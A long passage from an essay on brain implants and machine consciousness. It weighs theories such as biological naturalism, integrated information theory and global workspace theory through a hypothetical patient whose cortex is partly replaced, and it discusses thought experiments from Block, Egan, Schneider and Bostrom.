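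The Prima implant does something similar for the eye. It treats advanced macular degeneration, which destroys central vision by killing the light-sensitive cells in the middle of the retina. Surgeons place a wireless chip, 2 millimetres square with 378 pixels, under the retina. Camera glasses send it images as near-infrared light, which the chip turns into electrical signals. In a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could see meaningfully better. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that the European Union approved the device in July 2026, and that one patient has finished a 300-page novel with it. The head of the company that makes the implant compares the view to "looking through a straw".

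Cortical implants like Ruth's first one bypass the eye. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who was completely blind. Stimulating several electrodes together made her see spots of light, and over six months with the implant she learned to identify some letters and the edges of objects.

A memory prosthesis comes closer to imitating the inner workings of the brain. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues described one that they tested in epilepsy patients with electrodes in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. For each patient they built a mathematical model that used the firing of cells in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, to predict the firing that should follow in another part, CA1. While the patient looked at an image to be remembered, the system stimulated CA1 with the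 predicted pattern. Short-term memory for the images improved by 37 percent, and later recognition by 35 percent.

| Device | What it takes over | Living tissue that experience still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | The hair cells of the inner ear | The auditory nerve, brainstem and auditory cortex |
| Prima retinal implant | Light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina | The remaining retinal neurons, the optic nerve and the visual cortex |
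| Cortical visual implant | The eye, the optic nerve and the relay between that nerve and the cortex | The visual cortex around the electrodes, and the areas it sends signals to |
| Hippocampal memory prosthesis | Some of the signalling from CA3 to CA1 while a memory forms | The cortex, with the hippocampus still in place |

The sensory devices show that artificial signals can cause experiences. In Fernández's trial, a current from an electrode made a woman see a spot of light without needing a working eye. But these devices don't show that experience can occur in an artificial part, because living cortex received the signals in every case. Someone who thinks only neurons can feel would have predicted the same results.

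Cochlear implants are also poor evidence about how exact a replacement for the cortex would have to be. They can be crude partly because the brain learns, often over months, to make sense of an unfamiliar signal. If a surgeon replaced the auditory cortex, much of the tissue that does this learning would be gone, and the artificial part would have to adapt instead.

The memory prosthesis is different because its model computes something that brain tissue normally computes, but it assists the hippocampus without replacing it. Even a full replacement would be a weak test. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, but he still talked, did crosswords and, by all appearances, had experiences. An artificial hippocampus could therefore work perfectly without supporting any experience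 of its own. A more informative device would replace a region whose loss normally ends some kind of experience, as the loss of the primary visual cortex normally ends ordinary sight, but no device in the table does that.

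## Theories on which the physical makeup of the brain matters

Suppose Ruth's surgeon offers her two artificial visual cortices. One is a chip with a separate physical part for each neuron, and the parts affect one another as her neurons did. The other is an ordinary processor running a perfect simulation of her cortex. Both return exactly the signals her own tissue would have, so her behaviour can't reveal whether she consciously sees, and any prediction about that has to come from a theory of consciousness.

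Some theorists think consciousness needs living matter, or neurons in particular. If they are right, Ruth has reason to distrust both devices. Others think it needs a certain physical pattern of cause and effect, whatever the material. On that view, the chip might let her see but the processor would not. Evidence for one of these claims is usually not evidence for the other, though they are easy to confuse because both count against computers being conscious.

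### Self-maintenance

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle, whose own view was about the causal powers of brains. Seth relies heavily on autopoiesis, or self-production, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972. An autopoietic system continually rebuilds its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A living cell does both, whereas a car factory makes cars and not its own components.

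Seth connects this with consciousness through a theory of perception called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. A person's experience is the brain's current best guess about the causes of those signals. The brain also makes predictions about the body's internal state, mainly to keep that state within safe limits, and Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on this regulation.

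Each neuron has to keep itself alive too. Seth cites research by Chintaluri and Vogels on neurons that seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Such a spike signals to other cells and also protects the cell that produced it. Computer designers separate programs from machines so that the same software can run on any suitable hardware. Seth finds no such separation in the brain, so he sees little reason to assume that its processing could be separated from the living material without losing something important. He also appeals to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that treats staying alive and reducing prediction errors as closely related processes, but he acknowledges that its larger claims are disputed.

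All this shows at most that mental processing and self-maintenance are entangled in animals. A mechanical heart valve keeps blood flowing in one direction just as a living one does, even though it doesn't repair itself. Schwitzgebel objects that defenders of autopoiesis describe the appeal of linking life with mind but never explain at any length why a system that doesn't maintain itself couldn't be conscious. Seth says his case isn't conclusive, but he thinks his view is no more speculative than its main rival because every known conscious system is alive. That seems fair, but every known conscious system also contains DNA, and few people would conclude that consciousness requires it.

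Schwitzgebel also doubts that a requirement of self-maintenance would exclude machines. He imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, discards its faulty parts, and builds new ones or orders them online. Electromagnetism holds its modules together, so the robot has to keep using energy to avoid falling apart. When sensors detect light coming through cracks in its plastic shell, small tubes release fresh lacquer over the surface. It might also build copies of itself. The robot would not remake its parts chemically, as a cell does, but Schwitzgebel thinks it would meet the minimal definition of autopoiesis.

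Seth accepts that robots could regulate themselves in a nonbiological way, but he doesn't count this as autopoiesis. Since he also accepts that life might not have to be based on carbon, the disagreement is mostly about the level at which a system has to maintain itself. If it has to maintain itself at the level of molecules, the theory has to explain why rebuilding molecules matters to experience when replacing modules does not.

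The theory's implications for Ruth are also unclear, because either device would be a nonliving part of a living woman. If consciousness requires only that the whole organism maintains itself, she meets the condition. She might meet it even with an entirely artificial brain, as long as that brain kept regulating a living body. But if the tissue that supports an experience has to be alive, her sight is at risk. Seth's emphasis on single neurons suggests the stricter reading, although he is writing about AI, not patients.

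In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica make the much stronger claim that experience is fundamental to reality and that self-maintaining life is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. However, they use "consciousness" to mean undergoing the process of living, which continues in dreamless sleep, and they distinguish this from there being something it is like to be someone. They consider the objection that a machine might have felt experience without being alive, and reply that such experience would be so unrelated to ours that it would need a different name. This reply doesn't settle whether Ruth will see the cherry, because it only concerns what to call her experience.

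### Electrical rhythms

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, identifies a feature of living brains that a chip might lack. Neurons affect one another by firing and releasing chemicals, and engineers can physically build this network of influences into hardware. But brains also have slower electrical rhythms, detectable by electrodes on the scalp, that spread across large areas as charged atoms move back and forth across cell membranes. The rhythms and the firing of neurons affect each other, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the two are partly distinct.

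These rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies, bees and octopuses as well as in people. In an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, which Godfrey-Smith described in his earlier talk, flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. The researchers activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object more interesting. One of the brain's own rhythms, at roughly 20 to 30 cycles a second, then synchronised with the small object's flicker.

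Many neuroscientists think that brain rhythms are by-products of more important activity. The fly experiment doesn't refute this view, because the researchers changed the fly's attention, which then changed the rhythm. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that changing the rhythm directly would be more convincing. He cites a study in which an electrical device on people's scalps made one slow rhythm more synchronised, and their performance on memory tasks improved. The rhythms may therefore help with memory, but this doesn't show that they contribute to conscious experience.

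A computer can simulate the brain's rhythms without having them. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system that had them would need a new kind of hardware, with something like cell membranes and parts whose sizes and shapes affected the rhythms, though the system might not have to be fully alive.

Godfrey-Smith believes that two systems that did exactly the same things, inside and out, would not differ in consciousness, but he argues that a computer never does the same things inside as a brain. Someone who believes in organizational invariance could accept this by counting the brain's rhythms as part of its functional organization. Godfrey-Smith's view is therefore close to Cao's doubts about artificial neurons. It also gives engineers a goal, since they could design an artificial cortex to join in the rhythms of the surrounding brain.

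### Roles and mechanisms

According to the podcast Mindscape, Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, fragile things share the role of breaking when hit. A wine glass and a dry biscuit both fit this role, but through different physical mechanisms. Computational functionalism is the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Block argues that this view is premature because the biological mechanism might matter too.

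His caution is reasonable because humans and other animals have both the role and the mechanism. Scientists may find that people consciously see something only when their brains process it in a certain way. But that evidence would come from living brains, so it couldn't show whether the same processing in silicon would be enough for consciousness.

It is harder to say which mechanism would matter. Godfrey-Smith reports Block's suggestion that it might be the way nervous systems continually switch between electrical and chemical signalling, but also gives a more ordinary explanation for the switching. A brain that only broadcast chemicals would be slow and couldn't target its signals well, while a purely electrical one might be fast but hard to rewire through experience. Animals that have to be quick and also learn would tend to evolve the mixture, whether or not it had anything to do with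 feeling. Block could still be right, because the mixture could both help animals learn and produce experience, but its presence throughout the animal kingdom is weak evidence for his suggestion.

### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel's argument that humans are unlikely to be the only conscious species in a vast universe counts against some of these views much more than others. It relies on the principle that people shouldn't assume they are specially favoured without evidence that an outsider could recognise. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens such as floating gas bags, insect-like colonies with a group intelligence, and spaceship builders whose bodies work by hydraulics or by light reflected through capillaries. All of them can talk, plan and cooperate as richly as humans do.

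The argument is most difficult for a theory that requires neurons like those on Earth. It hardly affects Seth's theory, because all these creatures would be alive and maintain themselves. Godfrey-Smith's view is in between, since nobody knows whether an alien nervous system would have large-scale rhythms.

Schwitzgebel also mentions an exception, which is that an impartial observer could reasonably be more sceptical of a system designed to mimic conscious beings than of one that developed its behaviour in response to ordinary demands. This matters for Ruth because engineers would design an artificial cortex specifically to produce the outputs of a conscious person's cortex. The argument therefore gives her little assurance about her implant.

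### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. It does not require a conscious system to be alive or to have neurons. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives IIT as an example of a theory that bases consciousness on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

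Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much more a whole system determines its own past and future states than its parts would separately. For example, while someone holds down the button in the bell circuit, part A stays on, B takes the opposite of C's last state, and C copies B's last state. The present states of B and C therefore determine their next states, which picks out one possibility from four, or 2 bits of information. If someone cuts the wire from C to B and feeds B random signals instead, C's next state is still determined but B's is not, so only 1 bit remains. Cutting the wire from B to C also loses 1 bit. The pair is integrated because cutting either wire loses information.

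The result changes if A is included. IIT scores a system by the cut that does the least damage, and each cut removes influence in one direction only. No wire runs from B or C back to A, so a cut in that direction costs nothing, and the three parts together score zero. Only the loop of B and C is integrated. (The full theory uses more complicated measures and considers past states as well as future ones.)

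In a feedforward circuit, signals never travel from later parts back to earlier ones. Cutting the circuit in that direction therefore changes nothing, so Φ is zero no matter how large the circuit is or how intelligently it behaves. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attributes this result to the fact that such a system generates no more information as a whole than its parts do.

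According to IIT, when integrated systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose engineers connected Ruth's brain to an AI system so closely that the two together had a higher Φ than her brain alone. IIT implies that the combined system would then be conscious and her brain would no longer be conscious in its own right, even if all her neurons were still in place.

Φ can also change abruptly. Schwitzgebel points out that standard versions of IIT allow any amount of consciousness to appear or vanish when one bit of information is added to or removed from a system's surroundings. He counts this against IIT, and Chalmers would presumably call it a brute discontinuity. But someone who accepts this implication could use it to explain how a patient's experience might stop suddenly during gradual replacement.

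### A network and the computer that simulates it

An ordinary computer could, in principle, simulate every neuron and synapse in a conscious brain. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, suspect that this computer would break up into many small systems with low Φ rather than form one large system with high Φ, because each component in a digital circuit is connected to only a few others. Dense loops among the simulated neurons would not change this, since Φ depends on what the physical components do to one another.

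*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a network with a basic computer that simulates it exactly, both made of simple on-off units. The computer stores the network's rules as a program. To simulate the bell circuit, for example, it would fetch the stored states of A and C, calculate B's next state, store the answer, and then use the same components to calculate C's next state. B and C act on each other directly in the original circuit, but in the computer they are entries in memory.

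Findlay and colleagues found that, according to IIT, two systems can be functionally equivalent and still differ in experience. The result doesn't depend on what the simulated network does, because loading another program changes what is in the memory but not how the components are built and connected. They concluded that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour without having human experience, possibly even if it simulated the brain's neurons.

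*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people are. If IIT is right, Ruth therefore has a reason to choose the chip over the processor. With the processor, most of her remaining brain would presumably still form one integrated system, so she would hear sounds and feel pain. But her visual experience would be missing or greatly reduced, though she would still describe the cherry as before.

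IIT and organizational invariance agree about the chip, but they disagree about whether the processor has the same functional organization as the cortex. A follower of Chalmers can argue that it does, because the stored states still depend on one another in the right way. If the entry for C had been different, the entry for B would have been different too. A defender of IIT answers that this dependence passes through shared components whose own causal structure is nothing like the brain's. Examining the computer in more detail would not settle this dispute, because it is about which causes count.

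*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* uses gradual neuron replacement to criticise IIT's position. If digital simulations replaced a man's neurons, his Φ would fall while his reports stayed the same, so he would be in the same position as Joe in the fading qualia argument. Defenders of IIT can respond in the same way as other critics of that argument.

### Whether anyone could check the prediction

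An engineer can "unfold" the bell circuit into one without loops by replacing B and C with a row of copies of the pair, one for each time step. Each pair passes its states to the next and receives nothing back. With a hundred pairs, the bell rings for a hundred steps in the same rhythm as it does with the loop, even though only the loop has any integrated information.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into a general objection to IIT called the unfolding argument, which Hoel (2026) describes in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. For any network with loops, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs or approximates them as closely as desired. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If they replace the looped network with its feedforward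 equivalent, the reports stay the same, but IIT now predicts no consciousness. IIT's prediction therefore conflicts with what they infer from the reports in at least one of the two cases.

Johannes Kleiner and Hoel generalised this as the substitution argument, in which any swap that changes a theory's predictions without changing the reports causes the same problem. They also identified an opposite problem with theories that count a system as conscious whenever it behaves as if it were. The reports can never contradict such a theory, but the theory adds nothing to them. Hoel calls these theories trivial.

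Hoel thinks functionalist theories have the same dilemma. Every function that a program computes has a shortest program that computes it, which might contain nothing like a self-monitoring process. If substituting this program changes the theory's prediction about consciousness, the system's unchanged reports contradict the theory. If no substitution changes the prediction, the theory is only about behaviour.

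*What we are is more than what we do* defends IIT by arguing that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so functional criteria cannot determine who is conscious. On this view, people's reports are good evidence of consciousness because people have similar brains, and the same reports from a device that produces them in another way do not warrant the same trust. This position is consistent and is much like Schwitzgebel's reason for distrusting Joe.

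It also means that the evidence for IIT has to come from ordinary brains. Schwitzgebel describes studies in which researchers disturb the brain with an electromagnetic coil and record how complex the electrical response is. The response is generally more complex when people are awake or dreaming than when they are in a coma or a sleep phase with less dreaming. Damage to the cerebellum, which has less complex connections than the cortex, also affects consciousness much less than damage to the cortex. These results fit IIT well, but they show only that complex interaction accompanies consciousness in living brains, which supporters of several other theories could accept. They don't test the claim that a simulation of the same interaction would feel nothing.

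Another reply is that real brains keep learning. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues proved that a fixed feedforward network can't replace every looped network that keeps changing with experience. Hoel argues that theories which base consciousness on continual learning can avoid both of the problems he raises. This weakens the original unfolding argument, but it doesn't help test IIT on Ruth's processor, because a perfect simulation of her cortex would learn just as her cortex would have. She would give the same reports for the rest of her life with either device, even though IIT predicts different experiences.

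The substitution argument shows that advice to Ruth based on IIT would rest on trust in the theory, and that her progress after the operation could neither support nor undermine IIT. The theory could still be true, since a true theory could have consequences that nobody can check. By Hoel's stricter standard, such a conflict with the reports refutes a theory. That standard would eliminate most current theories of consciousness, so it may be too strict.

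### Theories on which a faithful replacement is enough

On Global Workspace theory, Ruth should see with either device. Her artificial cortex sends the usual signals to the rest of her brain, which selects and broadcasts them as before. If engineers replaced the whole brain, the workspace would still exist as long as the new system selected and shared information in the same way. A simulation could also have a workspace. Schwitzgebel notes that leading researchers Dehaene, Lau and Kouider argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

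Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The regions that do this monitoring would receive the same signals from Ruth's new cortex, so these theories also imply that she should see. Hakwan Lau, who defends one of them, argues that the visual cortex responds as strongly to stimuli people fail to see as to stimuli they see, once researchers control for task performance. If so, the difference between seeing and not seeing arises at a later stage of processing, and an implant in the visual cortex threatens experience less than one in the monitoring regions.

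These predictions assume that the theories are complete. The evidence for them comes from living humans and other vertebrates, so a workspace might produce consciousness only in combination with some biological condition that every test subject met. Simple machines make the problem more obvious, because any computer that reads its own memory represents its own processing in some sense, yet most people would not call it conscious. Those people may want to add a further requirement to the theory, but they have to specify it before they can assure Ruth that her chip meets it.

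### Predictions for four kinds of replacement

The table assumes that each replacement leaves behaviour unchanged. Most of these theorists discuss whole machines, so the entries for one neuron and the visual cortex are extrapolations from their views. Replacing one neuron makes little difference on any of the theories, except that Φ might occasionally be sensitive to a small change. "Brain-like hardware" means hardware with a physical part for each neuron and direct connections between the parts.

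| Theory | One replaced neuron | Replaced visual cortex | Whole brain on brain-like hardware | Simulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth's biological naturalism | Little or no change | Sight at risk if the tissue itself must be alive, and safe if only the person must be | Probably not conscious, unless the hardware is in some sense alive | Not conscious |
| Godfrey-Smith on electrical rhythms | Little or no change | Depends on whether the new part joins in the brain's rhythms | Possibly conscious, if the hardware has suitable rhythms | Probably not conscious |
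| Block on biological mechanisms | Little or no change | Sight might be lost | Might not be conscious | Might not be conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Probably little change | Sight kept with a brain-like chip, and lost or reduced with an ordinary processor | Conscious, if the causal structure matches | No consciousness like the brain's, though small parts of the computer might have a little |
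| Global Workspace theory | No change | Sight kept | Conscious | Conscious |
| Higher-order theories | No change | Sight kept | Conscious | Conscious |

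## AI components that produce the same results in a different way

An engineer replacing part of Ruth's brain would probably record the signals entering and leaving the tissue, then train an AI network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. This would be easier than copying the tissue neuron by neuron. Hampson's memory prosthesis already uses a model of this general kind, fitted to each patient's recordings. A trained network might do the tissue's job even if nothing inside it corresponded to the neurons, so the arguments about replacing neurons one at a time might not apply to it.

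### What the component has to match

Suppose a tumour is destroying the areas of Ruth's cortex that handle language, and three companies offer her a substitute.

- The text module takes in what people say to her and speaks the replies she would have given.
- The signal module sends the rest of her brain the same signals that her language areas would have sent, including those that make her imagine a sour taste when she hears the word "lemon".
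- The neural copy has an artificial part for each neuron, connected as the neurons were.

A friend on the telephone could not tell which component she had bought. Only the neural copy resembles the chips in Chalmers's fading qualia argument, because each of those chips does the local job of the neuron it replaces.

Ruth could be horrified while the text module kept giving the cheerful answers she used to give, as in the coherent version of Searle's story. The neural copy rules this out, but the text module would allow it because it would cut the rest of her brain off from its usual signals.

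The signal module also rules this out, as long as its signals are right. But training only fits a network to the examples it learned from and similar situations. Engineers could test the module for a year and still not know what signals it would send in a very different situation, such as the day Ruth's mother died.

Chalmers words his principle less strictly than his examples suggest, because it requires only a level of detail fine enough to determine behaviour. He allows that a level coarser than neurons might be enough, and mentions that a brain can even be described as two parts, the hemispheres. If each hemisphere counts as one part with an enormous number of possible states, a complete account of how those states follow from one another would determine everything the person does. Two machines with nothing like neurons inside could fit that account. The principle therefore needs fairly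 small parts if it is to be about more than behaviour, and it is unclear how small.

### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that gives sensible answers by a very unintelligent method. Its programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. The list is finite because there are only so many strings of letters that someone could type in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three lines, and picks again. To give the machine a consistent character, the programmers might base its remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

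Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves to the other.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises the objection that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This would be a good objection if the machine's replies eventually revealed that lack. But Block stipulates that they don't within the hour, and the programmers could prepare a longer list for a longer test.

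Block's example of a machine that looks up its replies in a list applies less well to real AI modules. Block himself accepts that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, rather than merely repeating its makers'. A real module also couldn't store every reply in a list. Schwitzgebel estimates that a table covering just five minutes of Chinese, at one character a second, would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model has much less storage, so it has to use regularities in language to produce its replies, which nobody wrote in advance.

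Block was also writing about intelligence, not experience. Most people will feel that looking up a line in a list involves no experience, but Schwitzgebel warns that intuitions formed on ordinary objects may be worthless for a list of that size. Block's example still shows that very different processes can produce the same answers, and the unfolding argument shows this for networks. Anyone who thinks the process matters to consciousness therefore needs to know more about an implant than how well it performs.

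### A spreadsheet for a visual cortex

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar thinks that any brain with the same inputs and outputs as a person's has the same experiences, whatever process connects them. He imagines a man called Blocky, who has an automated spreadsheet workbook in place of his visual cortex. Each row of a sheet lists a pattern of incoming signals, the pattern to send out in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. Changing sheets acts as memory, because it lets the same incoming signals produce different responses depending on which signals came before.

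Nobody could build this either. If a million nerve fibres feed the cortex, and each either fires or doesn't in a given hundredth of a second, a single sheet would need about 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows. But Pelczar only needs the case to be possible in principle. He borrows the switch from the dancing qualia argument, here to swap the workbook for a living visual cortex. Blocky would still believe his vision was steady, and Pelczar concludes that the workbook gives Blocky the same visual experience as the cortex.

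This is awkward for Chalmers, because the argument about the switch depends on the signals that the replacement sends to the rest of the brain, and a workbook can send the same signals as a chip. Someone who accepts the argument for the chip, but can't believe that a spreadsheet would let Ruth see a cherry, has to explain the difference. They could say that some of the man's beliefs about colour are located in the visual cortex and that a spreadsheet has no beliefs. Pelczar can reply that beliefs depend on the whole brain's inputs and outputs, but anyone who agrees with Block about the toaster will reject that.

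For the visual cortex, I think most readers will find it hard to put enough of a person's beliefs there to rescue Chalmers.

The language areas are different because they are probably heavily involved in forming and expressing judgements. If a module replaced them, it would be unclear whether Ruth still believed that she was conscious or only said so, and both of Chalmers's arguments depend on her believing it.

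### Evidence from a mimic

Schwitzgebel offers what he thinks may be the best argument for scepticism about consciousness in AI systems that behave very much like people. Predators avoid monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and recognise them by their wings. The viceroy butterfly has similar wings because the resemblance keeps predators away. Someone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic. It might be, but they would need separate evidence to conclude that.

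A doll that says "hello" is a mimic in the same sense. People who greet each other usually mean it, and the manufacturer copied the sound because buyers would recognise it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel argues that early language models were mimics too. Engineers trained them to continue text as a human writer would, and this training explains their fluent sentences without assuming that they had experiences. He concludes only that fluent speech from a mimic is not good evidence of consciousness, though it isn't evidence against consciousness either.

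The argument doesn't cover all AI. The Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, so its moves are good because they win, not because they look human. Newer language models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, which makes them somewhat less reliant on mimicry. Schwitzgebel thinks suspicion is still reasonable because these models are still fundamentally based on imitating human text.

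Ruth's text module is a clear case of mimicry. If a doctor asks whether she is still conscious, the module will answer yes because that is what she would have said before the operation, so her answer would be very weak evidence. A trained visual cortex is a subtler mimic, which reproduces the signals that the rest of her brain expects. The makers of a neural copy also want the right outputs, but they get them by copying the brain's internal organization, so they preserve more than its outward behavior. People who believe that consciousness depends on the substrate will doubt that this is enough. They will have the same doubt about a trained module, and its internal organization may be wrong as well.

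### Egan's jewel and brain drain

Greg Egan's story *Learning to Be Me* (1995), first published in Interzone in 1990 (Wikipedia, *Learning to Be Me*), describes an implant that learns to imitate a whole mind. The narrator is six when his parents tell him that a small dark jewel inside his skull is learning to be him. The jewel receives everything his senses receive and reads the chemical messages in his blood. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with his and, whenever they differ, rebuilds the jewel slightly to correct its thoughts. Years later, an owner can have the biological brain removed and live on with the jewel, which never wears out (Russell, 2022, *Learning to Be Me by Greg Egan*).

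The teacher trains the jewel much as engineers train a neural network, by making small changes that reduce the error. Comparing thoughts is a stricter test than comparing speech, but the jewel could still produce the same thoughts as the brain in a quite different way, so it need not be a functional isomorph.

In Egan's story the jewel is conscious. The narrator finds one day that he can't control his body. He works out that he is the jewel, and that he has diverged from the brain because his teacher failed. The brain, unaware of him, goes ahead with the operation, and he takes over its life.

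Susan Schneider uses the jewel, a device that learns to imitate its owner's brain, to argue that people would not survive a complete merger with AI. On the day before the operation that replaces the brain with the jewel, both are thinking. The owner was thinking with the brain before the jewel had learned anything, so the owner does not seem to be the jewel. Destroying the brain does not change the jewel, and it would be strange if it moved the owner's mind there. More plausibly, the owner dies and a duplicate takes over their life. Schneider calls this danger brain drain. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) likewise describes loss of identity as a possible result of enhancement.

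Her argument is persuasive about the jewel because two complete minds exist side by side. It is less persuasive about gradual replacement, where there is never a second mind that someone could mistake for Ruth. People who think a person is a pattern can also reject the argument by saying that the pattern was in both places and survives the loss of one.

Whether the jewel feels anything is a separate question. *The Future of the Mind* (Schneider, 2019) also criticises the assumption that sophisticated AI will inevitably be conscious. If the jewel had no experience, the operation would end the owner's life and leave no conscious being in their place.

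### Thinking too fast to be conscious

Kurzweil expects electronic minds to think thousands to millions of times faster than brains do. Agar worries that such speed could itself end experience. Much of what the brain does unconsciously, such as working out the path of a tennis ball or keeping the body upright, is far faster than conscious thought. There may be a speed above which no processing is conscious, and an accelerated mind might exceed it. Engineers could slow the circuits, but that would remove much of the reason for switching to them.

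However, the brain's quick processes, such as those that keep the body upright, are also specialised and share little information with the rest of the mind, so on Global Workspace theory they would be unconscious at any speed. And if engineers accelerated a whole brain evenly, the relative durations of its processes would stay the same. At a million times the speed, a thought that used to last half a second would last half a microsecond, but everything that responds to the thought would also be a million times faster.

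Agar's worry therefore holds only if consciousness depends on clock time, which it might. Schwitzgebel lists features that could be essential to consciousness, and one is that every experience seems to last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Nobody knows whether a faster brain would shorten that interval or eliminate it.

A more ordinary problem is that a fast part in an otherwise slow brain may skip steps the person would have experienced. Agar imagines an implant that does arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 5 by 5 by adding fives may be aware of passing 10, 15 and 20. If the implant only supplies the answer, 25, those experiences don't occur, whatever the implant is made of. The implant could also present each step to its owner, who would then find it hard to tell whether it was thinking or only reporting results.

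Assuming machines can't think, he compares the implant's owner to an Alzheimer's patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. The patient probably knows about her assistant, but the implant's owner might never notice that their mind was shrinking, because every task would still get done.

### Outsourcing until nobody is left

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how a whole society might lose consciousness by outsourcing mental functions. People upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers learn to isolate the modules of a mind and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload who needs to do accounts rents time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. Another hires a language module to put thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to run their personal life. Uploads who outsource are more efficient and overtake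 those who keep their own abilities. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody there to enjoy it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares such a society to a Disneyland with no children.

He has no objection to silicon minds, and he offers this scenario as a possibility, not a forecast. The scenario depends on five premises.

1. Engineers can take minds apart and make modules from different minds work together.
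2. Minds that hire modules and drop their own abilities do better than minds that keep them.
3. Competition is severe enough to push out the less efficient minds.
4. The modules, and the systems they form, are not conscious.
5. Nobody stops the process.

Dividing minds into standard modules may not work. Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient package could be about the size of a human mind. He replies that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and that nobody should be confident the same design would prevail among uploads. His reply is fair, but it gives no reason to be confident that standard modules would prevail.

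Efficient minds might also not outsource everything. Companies keep much of their work in-house because finding and supervising suppliers costs money. Using a module also does not remove the ability it replaces, though an upload that pays for its computing has a reason to delete whatever it no longer uses. A living person would gain much less from having idle cortex cut out, so the scenario is a far greater threat to uploads than to Ruth.

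The premise about competition is stronger than it looks from a rich country today, because uploads could copy themselves at will. Bostrom suggests that their population might double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall towards the minimum an upload needs to keep running, and small inefficiencies could be fatal. However, he distinguishes two ways conscious minds could lose. They might die out, which would leave nobody to experience anything, or they might survive in steady numbers while their share of the world's wealth kept falling. He considers both outcomes disasters.

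To prevent the loss of consciousness, Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising conscious minds. He thinks this would work only if countries coordinated worldwide, because any country that did it alone would fall behind.

The argument depends most on the premise that the modules feel nothing, which Bostrom supports mainly by analogy. People don't usually think that a corporation has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that deleting a piece of code hurts it. But a module copied from an uploaded mind differs from ordinary code because, if the upload was conscious, part of what made it conscious may be running inside the new system.

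### Whether consciousness does useful work

One reply to Bostrom is that competition would preserve consciousness because consciousness is useful. Ordinary experiences do seem to have wide effects. Schwitzgebel notes that people don't commonly feel a pain they can neither report nor act on. Global Workspace theory would explain this, because the sharing that makes information conscious also lets a person combine a memory, a sight and a goal into a new plan. A collection of hired modules would also have to share information to deal with anything unexpected. If the theory is right, the information sharing that makes the most successful collections succeed might also make them conscious.

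That is a real weakness in the scenario, but it depends on a theory tested only on humans and other animals. Consciousness could be useful in brains without being the only way to do the same work. Airliners, for example, carry far more than birds without flapping their wings. AI modules might likewise exchange short messages in a standard format, without anything resembling a workspace. Accepting organizational invariance doesn't rule this out either, since these systems would not be organized like a conscious brain.

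Bostrom considers another way conscious life might be useful enough to persist. A peacock's extravagant tail signals fitness because only a fit bird can sustain one, and uploads might keep up music, jokes and play to signal their own fitness. He doubts this because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could verify its fitness with fewer resources. Even a useful form of consciousness might not be worth much to those who had it. In a companion scenario, the workers are still conscious but spend their whole existence on repetitive drudgery.

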